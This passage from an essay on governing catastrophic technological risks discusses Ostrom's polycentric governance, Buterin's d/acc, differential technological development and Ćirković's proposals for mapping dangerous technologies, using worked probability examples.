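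Data collected for one purpose can later be used for another, as happened in Singapore during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government told people that it would use data from its TraceTogether system only to trace contacts of infected people. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. Apple and Google designed a different system that kept records of contacts on people's phones, so there was no central database for the police to search. This technical limit gave firmer protection than a promise, but it also meant that health officials learned less about how the virus was spreading.

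Bostrom replies that a careful system begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a crisis. This is possible, but people would have to judge how likely the crisis is and whether the first system would satisfy a frightened government. He adds that structured transparency could have flaws that appear only after it has run normally for a while, or could encourage other countries to copy the surveillance without the safeguards. Trask and colleagues warn that these tools are "morally agnostic". Several parties could follow every rule and still agree to oppress someone, so the choice of parties matters as much as the cryptography.

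### Many centres of authority

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources without relying on a central authority. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen drew lots for fishing sites and moved to the next site each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They had little need for inspectors, because the fisherman assigned to a site would notice if someone else took it.

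In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that managed shared resources successfully with others that failed. The successful communities tended to have clear boundaries, let users help make the rules, and monitor one another. Penalties were small for a first offence and grew if someone kept breaking the rules. A 2010 review of 91 later studies broadly supported her conclusions.

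Elinor Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority make their own decisions but take account of one another and share some rules. For example, cities, regions and countries can all cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty. No centre controls everyone, and people can copy whatever works elsewhere. The drawbacks are duplicated effort and gaps that nobody feels responsible for.

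Local success may not carry over to the whole world. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that larger groups find it harder to agree on rules and enforce them, that cultural differences can make this harder still, and that rapid change leaves less time to learn. Communities can also learn from one another's failures, whereas a global experiment has no parallel cases to learn from.

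The type of danger matters too. Suppose 50 communities each have a 90 per cent chance of managing a danger well. If their contributions add up, as with emissions, they can expect to control about 90 per cent of the problem. If one failure is enough to release a devastating pathogen, there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that all 50 succeed. A small penalty for a first offence is also of little use when that offence could kill billions.

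### Making attacks less harmful

Buterin's "d/acc" is a programme for reducing danger while keeping power widely spread. The "d" stands for several words, including decentralised, democratic and defensive, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier, provided they do not give a central authority more control. He thinks reducing danger and spreading power support each other. He expects easy attack to lead to either constant conflict or a protector who takes permanent control, but thinks free societies can survive without such a protector when defence is easy.

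His main illustration is a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it, and laboratories can make a vaccine from open instructions within weeks. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers detect the virus and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

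Defences against an outbreak can work even if many people take no precautions. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people also take precautions that prevent 60 per cent of the infections they would otherwise cause, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks, even though the other 40 per cent do nothing. By contrast, one lax state could cause a treaty on dangerous laboratories to fail. Filters and precautions at these levels would not stop a virus that each infected person would normally pass to nine others, because the average would fall only to about 2.9.

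Defenders also have to prepare for more than one weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that if governments regulated AI only lightly, the threat of retaliation would not be enough, and people would need an actual defence against each offensive technology. It leaves open whether this is feasible. If there were 20 such technologies, and an independent 95 per cent chance of a good defence against each, the chance of having all 20 defences would be only 36 per cent.

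Research on defence can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI built to protect against AI-enabled threats may speed up offensive capabilities, and that the balance between attack and defence can shift unpredictably. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in software helps whichever side uses it first. The report adds that AI that helps governments analyse large amounts of data could also enable surveillance and social control.

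Nielsen is "extremely uneasy" that almost every technical solution gives more influence to people who can build and control technology. Open designs such as Buterin's vaccine instructions would spread some of that influence, but most people would still depend on experts to judge whether the designs were safe.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order of invention affects the risk. Suppose a new weapon creates a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. Shortening the wait for a defence from five years to two would cut the total risk from 45 per cent to 21 per cent.

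He advises researchers not to work on laser methods of enriching uranium, which could make bombs easier to build, and to think twice before advancing DNA synthesis machines. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes deserve more support. But he warns that the principle cannot solve the problem alone if attack still has the advantage after people have developed every possible defence.

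One laboratory can speed up the development of a vaccine without anyone else's agreement. Slowing a dangerous technology is harder because other developers can continue, so it often needs the coordination that d/acc tries to do without.

Companies may also have too little reason to build defences. Nielsen points out that many kinds of safety are public goods, which benefit people who have not paid for them, so markets supply too little. He suggests considering an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, that would make companies pay for harms to others. Such a tax would be easier to set for past harms than for a catastrophe that might never happen. Buterin prefers legal liability. He suggests, for example, holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. But after a catastrophe there might be no working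 court, and no defendant could pay for the damage.

Buterin thinks the most compelling objection to his programme is that defences may not be ready if very powerful AI is only a few years away. He would rely on liability first, and turn to the weekly signatures only if he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary. Even a programme designed to avoid central control may therefore need an international way to slow AI down if time is short.

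### Studying the dangers and the people

Ćirković proposes studying dangerous technologies and dangerous people directly, before governments resort to mass surveillance. He suggests mapping possible technologies to show which inventions depend on which others. He compares the map's users to car mechanics, who know what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail, without knowing every part in detail. Aerospace engineers already combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations to compare possible technologies, and he thinks similar methods could help build the map.

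He answers the objection that the task is too complex by pointing out that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Such mistakes are a reason to try, but they do not show that this map is possible. Experts have also failed to see dangers. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

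Nielsen describes a planet where such a map would probably leave out the worst danger. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which normally puts out fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once they understand enough chemistry, they can easily start a fire that spreads across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example makes it easier to imagine a danger that is invisible until shortly before anyone can cause it.

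A good map could also guide attackers. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to build a crude nuclear bomb, but refused to give the details. Nielsen says that a physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. The most dangerous parts of the map would therefore need protection, perhaps with several keys, and someone would have to decide who could see them.

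Ćirković also proposes studying what turns people into members of the apocalyptic residual. He worries that surveillance could enlarge this group, and the problem would grow if governments responded with still more surveillance. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attacks but doubled the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000, there would be 160 successful attacks instead of 80. That is still far fewer than the 8,000 without surveillance, but the increase would matter greatly if even one successful attack could devastate civilisation. He suggests that people who oppose a totalitarian government may be easier to deradicalise because they already have a moral reason for their anger, but this is an intuition, and he calls for research to test it.

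### Where defence could replace coordination

Defence may be a good substitute for coordination against some Type-1 vulnerabilities. If 8,000 attackers could each kill a million people, together they could pass Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. Vaccines and clean air that prevented 90 per cent of those deaths would reduce the toll to 800 million, which is below the threshold. Reducing the number of attackers by 90 per cent would have the same effect. If each attacker could kill ten million people, neither measure would be enough alone. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear explosions, so governments would still have to stop the attackers in his "easy nukes" scenario.

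Some defences increase the danger in a Type-2a vulnerability. Missile submarines discourage a first strike, but a missile shield over a country's cities can encourage one, because the country might strike first and then rely on the shield to stop its rival's few surviving missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such shields in 1972, but the United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger shield, later called the Golden Dome, and Russia and China objected that it was destabilising. Rivals may therefore need to coordinate their defences as well as their weapons.

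Food reserves are less threatening to a rival. In 2022 Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Stored food, and crops that grow in cold, dim conditions, could save many of them even if diplomacy failed, but would not protect people in the cities under attack.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, most people would choose a harmless alternative without a treaty or a change in their values if it saved them more money than the harmful action did. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, largely because a few countries subsidised them and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. Governments may still need to agree on limits while the harmful option remains cheaper, as fossil fuels do for some uses.

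Coordination by definition cannot prevent a Type-0 disaster, so research and resilience matter more. Independent scientists can check the calculations before a risky experiment, and stored food or isolated refuges could help people survive an accident, though no refuge on Earth would help if an experiment destroyed the planet. Ćirković points out that settling space would let people test risky technologies far from the rest of civilisation, but he does not expect this to be possible soon.
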